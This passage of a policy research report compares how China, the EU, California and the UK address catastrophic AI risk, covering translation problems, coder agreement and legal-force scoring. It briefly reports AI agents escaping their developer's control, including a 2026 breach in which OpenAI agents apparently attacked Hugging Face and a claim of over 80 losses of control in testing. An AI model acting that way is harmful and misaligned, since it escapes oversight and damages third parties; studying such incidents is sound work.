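Zhang and colleagues take the texts largely at face value, as evidence that Chinese authorities now regard AI as a potential source of catastrophe. Jiang quotes two Chinese experts who agree. Hong Yanqing, of the Beijing Institute of Technology, said that the principle of preventing loss of control, new in version 2.0, must guard against runaway risks to human survival. Wang Yingchun, of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the same version a major leap in the logic of governance. Both comments appeared on official channels, where praise for the document might be expected, so the sequence of texts is more persuasive evidence. Between 2024 and 2026, loss of control went from the last item on a list to a governing principle, then appeared in a description of actual incidents, and finally in *Qiushi*.

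The second reading is that China writes these documents for foreigners. TC260 produced version 1.0 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme, and each version has an official English translation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* records that in early 2025 one of the country's top seven officials warned at Davos about unrestrained AI competition. Weeks later, Chinese institutions launched an AI safety association at a summit in Paris. A government that wants a say in global rules and relief from American export controls benefits from sounding responsible. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 even list foreign restrictions on chips and software among AI's safety risks, which is easier to do in Chinese because one word covers both safety and security.

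Sheehan and Singer set out the evidence for this reading but mostly reject it. They note that TC260 launched version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later, and that version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) confirms that version 3.0 also came out at the annual cybersecurity week, so its release shortly before talks with the United States was probably a coincidence. Signalling better explains the Action Plan and speeches at international conferences than it does a 130-page technical document with an appendix on managing AI agents.

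The third reading is that the concern is sincere but minor. Sheehan and Singer come closest to this view. They argue that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far and will probably continue to do so, and that Beijing currently gives more weight to development than to risk, "in both rhetoric and practice". The 2023 measures and the national standard support the first point. Version 3.0 of TC260's text supports the second, since it makes innovation the "first priority" and risk prevention the starting point.

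Defenders of the Chinese system could reply that regulators deal first with immediate harms, and that false or forbidden content appeared before dangerous agents did. They could add that China already reviews public models before release, which neither the EU nor any American state does. Adding a test for help with biological weapons would be a small administrative step, and Zhang and colleagues recommend much the same thing. This is a fair argument about what China could do, but it also makes the absence of such a test harder to explain if catastrophic risk is a high priority.

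The first and third readings are compatible, and together they fit the evidence best. Chinese officials appear more worried about catastrophic risk each year, but have so far done little to address it in rules that bind companies. The signalling reading helps explain tone and timing but explains less of the domestic material.

The promised AI law is the most important evidence that would help to settle whether catastrophe is a minor theme in Chinese policy. A requirement to test for dangerous capabilities before release would be strong evidence that it is not, while a law about labels, content and support for industry would suggest that it is. A decision that went against China's own interests would be even more revealing. Free downloadable models are central to the strategy of many Chinese companies, so if regulators held one back because of a biological or cyber risk, that would be hard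 to explain as signalling or indifference. GLM-5.3's staged release would be an early example if officials turned out to have asked for it.

Documents that foreigners rarely read could test the signalling view. If the concern is real, loss of control should turn up in Chinese-only material, such as provincial emergency drills, tenders for testing equipment and training courses for inspectors. If it appears almost exclusively in bilingual texts and speeches to foreign audiences, the signalling view would deserve more credit than it gets here. The wording is likely to vary, because Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no settled definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese.

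### How China scores

| Form of attention | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | 2 for loss of control, 1 for CBRN and cyber offence | TC260 describes AI that copies itself and competes with humanity for control. It names the other two pathways without clearly indicating the scale of harm. |
| Duty | Weak | Binding rules require an assessment before release, but it mainly concerns content. |
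| Enforcement | None known | Regulators review models before release, with no public case that turned on catastrophic risk. |
| Resources | Unmeasured | Several state institutes test models, but no budget or headcount separates out work on catastrophic risk. |

The scores for loss of control and CBRN are based on the wording of version 2.0, so anyone working to a cut-off in December 2026 would need to check both against version 3.0. If TC260 dropped the reference to a contest with humanity, the framework's score for loss of control would fall to 1, and only the *Qiushi* essay would still score 2. The CBRN score is also borderline, because version 2.0 refers to greater risks to peace and security "across all regions", which some coders would accept as a description of mass harm.

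China's "weak" rating for duty reflects what its requirements cover, not how strict they are. China has more power over releases than California does, because a provider that fails its assessment cannot lawfully offer the service to the public. California requires less of companies, but its requirements address catastrophic risk. A comparison of how strictly governments control AI in general would put China well ahead, and those results should appear in a separate column from the duty ratings.

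The enforcement entry is the least certain. Chinese regulators often deal with companies in private, so an instruction to delay a model or remove a capability might never become public. "None known" therefore refers only to the public record, which is less complete in China than in Brussels, where a spokesman announces the Commission's warnings.

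## Coding the same idea in different languages

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework lists "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" as a risk. TC260 is describing misuse, in which terrorists use a model to learn how to make weapons. A researcher who searches the English text for "loss of control" may mistake this item for a warning about AI that escapes its operators. The codebook tags the passage as CBRN misuse, and Sheehan and Singer also discuss it separately from loss of human control over AI.

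The same search misses the passage the researcher wanted. TC260's item on AI that copies itself and competes with humanity is headed "loss of human control" in English, which does not match the exact phrase. Even a perfect translation would not fix these errors, because a search of the Chinese text makes them too. In Tsinghua CISS's glossary, which prints both items in Chinese and English, a search for *shikong* (失控), the usual word for loss of control, finds the weapons item but misses the item on runaway AI, which instead uses *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), to break away from human control.

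Dropping *shikong* from the search would not help, because TC260 also uses it in the ordinary sense, for example when it calls for emergency responses to stop AI from getting out of control. One measure, on building consensus about loss-of-control risks, should get both tags because it starts with stricter rules for AI in nuclear, biological and chemical settings and ends with tests for whether a model might escape control. For each passage, coders should ask what has escaped, and from whose control. They should tag the passage as loss of control if the answer is an AI system, and as CBRN misuse if it is knowledge of how to make a weapon.

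### *Anquan*, *shikong* and *kekong*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao 2026), a paper for Chinese computer scientists, borrows a simple distinction between them. Safety means that a system does not harm its surroundings, and security means that threats in the surroundings do not harm the system. A car's perception software poses a safety problem if it performs poorly and a security problem if an attacker poisons its training data. Chinese engineers call both *anquan* risks.

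A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may therefore be about stolen model weights, a model that helps someone build a weapon, or forbidden political content. Translators differ on whether to render the word as "safety" or "security". TC260's own English text of version 2.0 uses "safety" throughout, while *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a law firm's note on version 1.0, uses "security" in its title. A researcher who searches English titles for "AI safety" could include or exclude the same framework depending on who translated it.

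Translating from English into Chinese can also cause this confusion. Zhao points out that Chinese writers normally translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*, so a coder reading in Chinese might not notice that Britain's institute had changed its name.

Zhao wants Chinese scholars to reserve *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. The proposal doesn't change the official names of laws and standards, so it will do little to help people who code government texts. They don't need it, because the codebook sorts passages by the kind of harm. A rule on protecting model weights scores 0 unless the passage connects theft of the weights with large-scale harm, whether the translator wrote "safety" or "security".

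*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable", but what must be controllable, and by whom, varies even within one speech. The first two rows below come from Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, and the last two from version 2.0 of the framework.

| Chinese phrase | Subject | English versions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) | Chips and basic software | "autonomous, controllable"; "self-controlled" | 0 |
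| *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控) | AI in general | "safety, reliability, and controllability" | 0, borderline |
| *kekongxing* (可控性) | Filters on what a model outputs | "controllability" | 0 |
| *shikong fengxian* (失控风险) | Threats to human survival | "uncontrolled risks"; "runaway risks" | 2 for loss of control |

Xi's phrase in the first row is about supply chains. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) translates it literally as "autonomous, controllable". An editor's note in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, says the phrase clearly means freedom from problematic foreign dependencies or interference. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* also explains that Xi wanted independence from foreign suppliers, but translates the phrase as "self-controlled". A coder who saw only that translation could think Xi was calling for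 AI that controls itself, which is close to what people worried about loss of control want to prevent.

The second phrase does concern how AI behaves, but its score is borderline. It could score 1 because "controllable" is a weaker version of Xi's remark that AI should always remain under human control, which scores 1. It could also score 0, since Chinese leaders have repeated these three words since at least 2018 without naming a danger. DigiChina translated the first word as "secure" in 2018, but contributors to its 2025 forum wrote "safe". A researcher relying on these translations would conclude that Chinese leaders had moved from security to safety, although they had used the same word both times.

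In the last row, the English is harder to code than the Chinese. "Uncontrolled risks" could mean any risks that people manage badly, whereas *shikong* suggests that something is out of control. China Daily (2025) used a phrase closer to the Chinese, "runaway risks", when it reported a law professor's commentary on the same principle. The rest of TC260's sentence, about human survival and keeping AI under human control, makes the meaning clear in both languages, so coders should read whole sentences even when a keyword has already located the passage.

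It is also unclear how much control people must lose before it counts as *shikong*. Tsinghua CISS found no settled definition in Chinese writing on AI, so it proposed that the term apply when either the system fails to operate as people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition covers almost any malfunction, including cases that the codebook treats as Deviation and scores 0. The second is much closer to what the codebook counts.

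The glossary also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means organising, coordinating or planning the group's actions as well as supporting it. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts. An AI coding agent that deletes files unprompted is outside its user's effective control but probably still under overall control. The analogy is imperfect because members of an armed group can choose to disobey, but the distinction could help two coders find out why they disagree about a passage.

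Chinese and English coders should compare definitions before they start. Experts from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution did something similar in February 2025. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and then each defined nine of them. A coding team could have its Chinese and English readers define the codebook's main terms separately, then rewrite any rule that uses a term they defined differently.

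### Native-language coders, translations and language models

Coders who read each text in its original language are the best judges of a phrase such as *zizhu kekong*, because they know how officials normally use it. But this means different people code the Chinese and English texts. If the Chinese team is stricter about what counts as a mention, China will get a lower score, and readers will not be able to tell from the results whether the team or the government caused it. Bilingual coders who read both sets of documents reduce this problem, but they are hard to find, and most read one language better than the other.

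The second procedure is to translate everything into English and have one team code it. Political scientists have good evidence that machine translation works for some purposes. *No Longer Lost in Translation* (de Vries, Schoonvelde and Schumacher, 2018) compared machine translations of European Parliament debates with human ones. With "bag-of-words" methods, which count the words in a document and ignore their order, the two kinds of translation produced very similar word counts and topics. Later tests on other political texts and newspapers have mostly had similar results.

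This result supports using machine translation to identify Chinese documents that discuss weapons or emergencies. It is much weaker evidence for using it to code catastrophic risk, where the score may depend on one sentence. A few mistranslations hardly matter in a count of thousands of words. But if a ministry mentions loss of control once in 80 pages and the software translates it as "uncontrolled risks", the coder may miss the only relevant passage.

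Official translations avoid some of these mistakes but introduce other problems. Mokry's *What is Lost in Translation?* (2022) examines differences between Chinese foreign policy statements and their official English versions. A China Focus article, *What's Lost in Translation?*, argues that researchers outside China rely heavily on such statements but rarely consider whether the English matches the Chinese. The Australia-China Relations Institute's *'Translators and traitors'* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's translations vary in quality and may convey a different message from the original, perhaps sometimes on purpose. TC260's framework is a technical text from another body, so its translation may not have the same faults. Still, a government that wanted to reassure foreigners could do so in the English version alone, so the score should be based on the Chinese version.

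A team that has to work from translations should keep the Chinese sentence beside the English one and leave *anquan*, *shikong* and *kekong* untranslated. The coder then knows where the translator would have had to choose between English words, and can ask a Chinese reader about only those passages.

Multilingual language models can read the original texts and apply one set of instructions to every language, which should make the scores more consistent. A study by Semitsu and colleagues at the Japan AI Safety Institute gives some idea of how well this works. Five models compared the British institute's research agenda with nine other texts on 15 subjects, and scored each similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Three AI safety researchers then scored two of the nine pairs, those with Biden's executive order and Trump's AI Action Plan. The models' scores differed from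 the researchers' by between 1 and 2 points on average.

A gap of that size means that the models did little or no better, on average, than someone who gave every subject a 2 without reading any of the documents, and some models probably did worse. That person would have been only about 1.1 points away from the researchers, whose published scores show that they differed from one another by about 0.8 points on average.

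The test was hard for the models in some ways. All five have downloadable weights, two are fairly small, and the instructions included no detailed scoring rules or examples. The best models of December 2026 would probably do better with a full codebook. But the test was also easier because another model had already extracted the relevant activities and sorted them by subject, a step nobody checked. The researchers also scored from the extracted items and the models' summaries, so the test could not reveal what the summaries had left out.

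The choice of subjects is a bigger limitation for a study of catastrophic risk. Of the 15 subjects, the one closest to catastrophic risk combines CBRN weapons, dual-use technology, autonomous agents and critical infrastructure. A similarity score for that subject can't show whether two governments share a worry about pathogens or about power grids. The team used only Japanese for the instructions and results, so the size of the language effect is unknown.

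Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, raise a related concern about legislators and analysts who already use commercial models to score AI bills. The scores vary with the model and the wording of the prompt, and users can rarely see the value judgements behind them. They propose writing down the scoring rules. Semitsu and colleagues suggest using several models and combining their answers by vote. Voting helps when models make different mistakes, but if they all interpret *shikong* as AI escaping control, they will all get the weapons item wrong.

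On this evidence, native-language coders should decide the scores, and models should help them find passages. A model can search every Chinese document on a ministry's website, mark anything that might concern catastrophe and quote the original sentence. It should mark doubtful passages too, because a coder can reject a bad suggestion in seconds but won't see a relevant passage that the model left out. The coders should also read a random sample of the unmarked passages to estimate how many relevant ones the model missed.

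### Why 96% agreement can be poor

Whichever procedure a team uses, two coders should read some of the same passages independently to check that the rules are clear. The result is usually reported as a percentage of agreement, which is misleading for a rare subject such as catastrophic risk. If two coders each mark 30 of 1,000 passages as relevant but have only 10 of these in common, they still agree on 96% of the passages, mostly because there are 950 that neither marked.

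| | Coder B marks it | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks it | 10 | 20 |
| Coder A does not | 20 | 950 |

The coders agree on 960 passages, or 96%. Neither coder marked 950 of these, most of which were probably easy to judge. A third coder who marked nothing would agree with each of them on 97% of passages.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this by asking how much agreement the coders would have reached by chance. If each had marked 3% of the passages at random, both would have marked a given passage with a probability of 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and neither would have with a probability of 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 0.9418. Kappa is the improvement on chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

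(0.96 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The coder who marked nothing would score 0. Researchers often look for 0.7 or 0.8, so 0.31 is poor, and these coders need clearer rules before they continue. If they had shared 25 of their 30 passages, percentage agreement would have risen only from 96% to 99%, but kappa would have risen from 0.31 to 0.83.

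Kappa tends to fall as a category becomes rarer, even if the coders are just as careful, so kappas from samples with very different shares of relevant passages are hard to compare. Publishing all four counts, as in the table, lets readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer. For the 0-to-2 mention scores, a weighted kappa is more suitable because it treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

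A high kappa within each language doesn't make scores comparable across languages. Two people coding Chinese documents could reach a kappa of 1 while both overlooking passages that use *tuoli renlei kongzhi* ("escape human control") instead of the more noticeable *shikong* ("loss of control"). China's score would then be too low.

### Correcting for unequal detection

The size of this error is easy to calculate. Suppose that 5% of the passages in both the English and the Chinese documents really concern catastrophic risk. The English coders detect 90% of these and the Chinese coders 60%, and both teams wrongly mark 1% of the other passages. The shares they report are:

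- English: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.45%
- Chinese: 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.95%

The Chinese share looks more than a quarter smaller, although the governments wrote about the subject equally often. A researcher who knows the error rates can undo the damage:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

This gives (0.0545 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 5% for the English documents and (0.0395 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01) = 5% for the Chinese ones.

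The correction depends on accurate error rates, and for a rare subject it is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the researcher assumed that the Chinese coders made no false positives, the corrected share would be 6.6%, while an assumed rate of 2% would give 3.4%. An error of one percentage point in this rate therefore moves the estimate by slightly more than the 1.5-point gap that the correction was meant to remove.

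To estimate a detection rate of about 60% to within 10 points either way, a researcher needs around 90 passages that actually concern catastrophic risk. If only 5% of passages qualify, experts would have to read about 1,800 chosen at random to find that many.

### Coding the same text twice

The test is easier with texts that exist in two languages. If one team codes the Chinese version and another codes the English version, any difference in their results can't come from the policy, because both teams are coding the same one. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework suits this because it is a single bilingual document, with the English at the back, according to SESEC. TC260 also supplied the English text of version 1.0. Both versions contain far more passages on catastrophic risk than a typical government document, so the teams would have less to read.

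The test matters more for China than for the other three. British and American texts are in English, and the AI Act exists in all 24 official EU languages, each version equally authentic in law. A team can therefore code those three jurisdictions in English from legally authentic texts. Any error caused by language affects only China's score, so it can't cancel out when the four are compared.

In an invented example of the test, a researcher divides the bilingual framework and similar documents into 400 pairs of matching passages, and neither team of coders sees the other's version. The English coders mark 34 passages and the Chinese coders mark 24. Both teams mark 20 of these, which leaves 14 marked only by the English coders and 4 marked only by the Chinese coders. If both teams were equally likely to be the one that marked a disputed passage, a split at least this uneven would occur only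 about 3% of the time, so the researcher can be fairly confident that the difference is systematic.

A bilingual panel then reads the disputed passages and works out the cause of each dispute. A coder may have missed something, or the codebook may have been unclear. Both coders may also have been right about what they read because the translator changed the meaning, in which case the Chinese wording decides. Suppose the panel accepts all 20 shared passages, 10 of the 14 that only the English coders marked and 2 of the 4 that only the Chinese coders marked. That makes 32 correct passages, of which the English coders found 30 (94%) and the Chinese coders 22 (69%). Of the remaining 368 passages, the English coders wrongly marked 4 (about 1.1%) and the Chinese coders 2 (about 0.5%). The correction needs these detection and false-positive rates. The panel should also read some of the passages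 that neither team marked, since both detection rates will be too high if the teams missed the same correct passages.

Having separate teams code the English and German versions of the AI Act can show how much of the difference comes from using two teams. German suits this test because *Sicherheit*, like *anquan*, means both safety and security. If English and German coders differ on the Act about as much as English and Chinese coders differ on the framework, the likely cause is inconsistent coding, and the coders need more training. A much larger gap between the English and Chinese coders would suggest that the difference comes from the language or the translation. The Act has few passages on catastrophic risk, so this test can detect only a large difference between teams.

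Parallel texts are also biased. An official translator has already decided what each use of *anquan* and *shikong* means, and officials tend to translate documents they want foreigners to read. Coders will probably find it harder to recognise catastrophic risk in a provincial emergency plan full of set phrases, so they may detect it less often in such documents than the test suggests. A careful study would also have the bilingual panel check a small sample of untranslated documents, and would publish China's result with and without the correction. If the correction changes China's place in the ranking, the ranking is too uncertain to rely on.

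## Weighing texts with different legal force

The mention scores don't measure a text's legal force. A coder might find a sentence about AI escaping human control in each of four texts: a Californian statute, a Chinese technical standard, the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute and an essay in the Party journal *Qiushi*. All four could earn the same score for mention, yet only the statute can cost a company money. For loss of control, the *Qiushi* essay scores 2 and the EU's code of practice scores 1, although only the code helps regulators decide whether a company has obeyed the law.

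The four sentences can share a second scale if it measures only what happens to a company that ignores the text. A document's title is a poor guide to this, because a standard in one country may have the same effect as a statute in another.

### Comparing rules that solve the same problem

Comparative lawyers usually handle this difficulty with the functional method. They start with a practical problem, such as a landlord who evicts a tenant without notice, and look for whatever addresses it in each country. That may be a housing statute in one country and a line of court decisions in another. If both prevent the eviction, they are functionally equivalent and should be compared with each other.

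*The Functional Method of Comparative Law* (Michaels, 2006) distinguishes several ideas of function that comparative lawyers tend to mix, and proposes building the method on functional equivalence. Michaels argued that this version of the method is a strong tool for understanding and comparing laws but a weak one for evaluating them. Brand's *Conceptual Comparisons* is harsher and attributes the method's dominance to a lack of alternatives. These limits matter little for choosing which texts to compare but more for scoring them, because two rules can address the same problem even if one is much weaker.

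Incident reporting is a good function to start with. Its purpose is to have the company that knows most about a model promptly tell a public authority when the model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.

The same term can mislead even within a single law. The AI Act contains two duties to report "serious incidents". Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, while Article 55(1)(c) covers models with systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) expressly left the Article 55 duty out of its draft guidance on Article 73. A coder who searched for "serious incident" and read only that guidance would miss the duty that applies to models with systemic risk.

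The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a useful test of what each jurisdiction has in place.

*European Union.* Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code adds deadlines of two to 15 days. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI informed the AI Office about the breach. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. OpenAI also disclosed the breach to the public, so it is hard to know how much difference the duty made.

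California's SB 53 has a dedicated reporting system. The form asks for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the California Legislature. Members of the public can also use the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the law did not cover the breach, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the narrower scope a mistake, and OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

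On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under a different law, the state's general ban on unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, an investigation under a law that has nothing to do with AI produced information that the AI statute had not. The investigation is still a poor substitute for a reporting duty, because it came months after the event and, the state alleges, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

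No UK statute requires a developer to report such an incident. Data protection law requires organisations to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours, but that duty falls mainly on the organisation that held the data. In a case like Hugging Face's, the victim might therefore have to report the breach even if the developer had no duty to.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover, but that is a different problem from an AI emergency. Its cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents, but they might not cover a developer whose agent attacked someone else's network. TC260's guide to AI emergencies is more relevant, but it is voluntary.

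| Jurisdiction | What does the job | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Article 55(1)(c), with deadlines in the code | Some future incidents may fall outside the duty |
| California | SB 53, and the attorney general's investigative powers | SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach |
| US federal government | No general duty | Depends on companies' cooperation |
| UK | Voluntary disclosure, and general data protection law | The duty may fall on the victim |
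| China | General cybersecurity rules and voluntary guidance | No clear duty to report loss of control |

A researcher who searched for AI laws would have missed the Californian lawsuit and both sets of general rules. They would also have given California full credit for incident reporting, based on a law that did not apply to the year's best-known incident.

### What went wrong when economists scored law

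Economists have scored legal rules on a large scale for almost 30 years, and two of their best-known indexes had serious faults. In *Law and Finance* (1998), Rafael La Porta and three colleagues scored 49 countries on six rules that protect shareholders, giving one point for each rule a country had. Common law countries scored higher on average than civil law countries, and higher scores went with larger stock markets and less concentrated ownership of companies. More than 100 published papers later used the index.

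For *'Law and Finance' Revisited* (2008), Holger Spamann, a legal scholar at Harvard, collected the data again for 46 of the countries and had to correct the scores of 33, including 25 of the 30 civil law countries. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest.

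Many of the errors came from applying a vague definition inconsistently. Austria and Germany had almost identical rules on existing shareholders' rights to buy new shares, but only Austria got the point. Finland and the United States both let companies adopt cumulative voting (a way for minority shareholders to elect directors) without making it the default, but only the United States got the point. The original definitions did not specify whether a rule had to be mandatory or whether a default or an option was enough. Anyone scoring a voluntary code on AI also has to decide how binding a rule must be to count.

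Spamann also tried reading the definitions generously enough to keep the American score at 5. When he applied that reading to every country, the average was 4.38 for common law countries and 4.37 for civil law ones. The common law advantage disappeared under both the strict and the generous reading, so it had depended on applying the definitions inconsistently.

Several famous results did not hold under the corrected index, which showed no link between shareholder protection and dispersed ownership, larger stock markets or resilience in the Asian financial crisis of 1997. The link with efficient investment remained, and other indexes still showed a link between investor protection and larger markets. The published version, *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (Spamann, 2010), gives the same number of corrections and the same correlation.

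The World Bank's Doing Business report had a different problem, in that its scores mattered to the governments it ranked. According to a review by outside academics, *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), the report compared business regulation in about 190 economies, and the Bank cited it as a basis for $15.5 billion in lending.

In October 2017, a draft of Doing Business 2018 ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, found that senior staff then looked for ways to improve China's position. They considered adding Hong Kong's data, which would have put China 70th. A small group instead changed three data points, one of them the score for a Chinese law on loans backed by collateral. That law was convenient because experts disagreed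 about its effect, so staff could defend a higher score, and because no other country had the same law, so no other score would change. The three changes added nearly one point to China's score and returned it to 78th.

The law firm that the Bank hired to investigate found no misconduct by Chinese officials, but it did find that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had become directly involved in efforts to raise the ranking. Georgieva strongly denied the findings, according to South China Morning Post's *World Bank review finds ‘pattern of government interference’*. Staff also altered Saudi Arabia's data two years later to lift the country above Jordan in a list of the most improved countries. On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) announced that it would end the report.

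A ranking of governments on catastrophic AI risk would attract similar pressure if anyone important used it. The pressure would fall on scores that depend on debatable judgments, such as whether a Chinese security assessment counts as a duty or whether the EU's research exemption covers escapes during testing. With only four jurisdictions, changing one score could easily reverse the order of two of them.

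### Published reasons, local lawyers and a column for practice

Spamann's method is still a good model. Local lawyers answered a questionnaire and often many rounds of follow-up questions. Spamann then checked their answers against each country's legal materials. A 15-page protocol explained how to score difficult cases, and a 197-page appendix documented the law behind the scores, so a critic could dispute one entry without distrusting the whole index.

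For AI policy, each score should come with the exact clause, the version date, a sentence of reasoning and the name of the lawyer who checked it. Two lawyers per jurisdiction would be better than one, and at least one should have no AI companies as clients. In Doing Business, on average, 14% of economies had only one or two respondents for an indicator.

The academic reviewers' other main complaint was that Doing Business measured rules on paper. It asked experts how long a hypothetical firm would need to register if it followed every rule, while a separate World Bank survey asked real firms how long they had waited for a licence. Across countries, the correlation between the two measures was close to zero. The questions were not identical, so some difference was expected, but a correlation that low means one measure cannot stand in for the other. Alfaro and colleagues recommended that the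 Bank collect far more data on firms' actual experience, abolish the overall ranking and publish respondents' anonymised answers.

The Bank's replacement, B-READY, follows much of this advice. Its *General Methodology* describes one set of scores mainly for written rules and two others mainly for public services and results in practice, with data from firms as well as experts. B-READY still averages the three into a single score for each topic, so a country with excellent laws that officials ignore can score the same as one with modest laws that work. A study of AI policy can avoid this by reporting law and practice in adjacent columns without combining them.

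### A scale of legal force

Ranking texts by their consequences is more reliable than the usual ranking by type, which puts statutes at the top and speeches at the bottom. Ranking by type assumes that a "code" or a "standard" means the same thing everywhere.

| Level | What can happen to a company that ignores the text | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | An authority can punish it or keep its product off the market | Article 55 of the AI Act; SB 53 for large developers; China's 2023 measures |
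| 3 | It breaks the law, but the authority in charge cannot yet penalise it, or cannot penalise a company of its kind | Article 55 before August 2026; SB 53's reporting duty for smaller developers |
| 2 | It loses a recognised way of showing that it obeys a binding rule | The EU's code of practice |
| 1 | Nothing, although officials have advised it to act | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework |
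| 0 | Nothing, because the text asks nothing of it | The British institute's research agenda; the *Qiushi* essay |

Coders should score clauses rather than whole documents. The AI Act's recitals get a 0, while most of its articles get a 4. Scores also depend on the date. Cornelißen reported that in September 2026 a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". That change is a move from 3 to 4 on the scale. The Hugging Face breach happened a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI had a reporting duty that the AI Office could not yet enforce.

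Scoring each clause separately also shows that a stricter deadline can have less legal force. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but this deadline is at level 2 because it appears only in the code. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and its deadline is at level 4 for large developers. The levels don't reflect which incidents a rule covers.

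The British institute's agenda and the *Qiushi* essay both score 0 for legal force, but they still count towards mention. Readers would misread the legal-force scale only if they took it for a measure of overall attention.

### Three cases that strain the scale

China's 2025 national standard on generative AI supplies the tests for a compulsory security assessment, and a company would need a good reason to design its own. The standard's official label, "recommended", would put it at level 1, but it belongs at level 2 if regulators accept those tests as evidence. If they reject applications that depart from the standard, its effect in practice is close to level 4.

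The coder should therefore record the standard's formal legal level and put evidence of its use in the practice column. Useful evidence would include a regulator's application form that cites the standard, or a lawyer's account of why a model failed. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng's remark that regulators can use TC260's framework as a yardstick is weaker evidence because it describes only what they could do. Raising the standard's level would raise China's score on catastrophic risk only slightly, since few of the standard's tests address that risk.

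*American state laws.* SB 53 is at level 4 and needs only a dated note that says "contested", because Congress could override it and the federal government wants courts to strike such laws down. Its level should not be discounted for that risk, since companies have to obey the law until a court or Congress removes it. The levels also show only an order, so arithmetic on them is meaningless. Halving SB 53's score for an even chance of survival, for example, would reduce it from 4 to 2 and equate a statute in force with a voluntary code. The same note should go beside Article 55 where it concerns testing before release, because lawyers disagree about the research exemption.

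Level 2 fits the formal status of the EU's code of practice, but officials treat its wording with unusual seriousness. The European Commission's October 2026 report on responsibility for systemic risk interprets one commitment with the methods lawyers use for statutes, looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose. It also applies general principles of EU law, such as proportionality. For companies that sign, the AI Office may read the code much as a court reads a law.

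The code's strong use in practice should be noted, but it doesn't justify a 4, because the Commission still cannot fine a company for breaching the code alone. The duty to assess systemic risks is therefore at level 4, and the instruction to include loss of control among those risks is at level 2. Merging the two would suggest, wrongly, that the EU had legislated against loss of control by name.

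### Whether legal systems are too different to score

Some scholars would reject any common scale of legal force. Legal systems differ in how they solve problems as well as in what they decide, and Max-EuP's *Comparative Law* (2012) describes these differences as legal culture. On this view, a level such as "an authority can punish it" hides most of what matters. An American developer can challenge a penalty in court and may win, while a Chinese company may give way to a phone call from an official who cites no rule. The same score of 4 would then describe a negotiation between lawyers in the US and an unconditional order in China.

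Earlier legal indexes give this objection some support. Alfaro and colleagues thought that bankruptcy law and practice differed so much between countries that the subject needed its own report, outside Doing Business. Spamann made a similar point about shareholders' right to sue. One country may favour shareholders on costs and another on how strictly judges review a company's decision, so a single score for how well the right works would have to weigh costs against strictness of review. Regulation of advanced AI is newer than either subject, and there are almost no court decisions interpreting it.

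Despite their criticisms, Spamann expected quantifying law to last, with better methods, and the reviewers wanted to keep most of the separate indicators. Both most strongly criticized claims that require a lot of the data, such as that a country's whole system earns a 5 or ranks 78th in the world.

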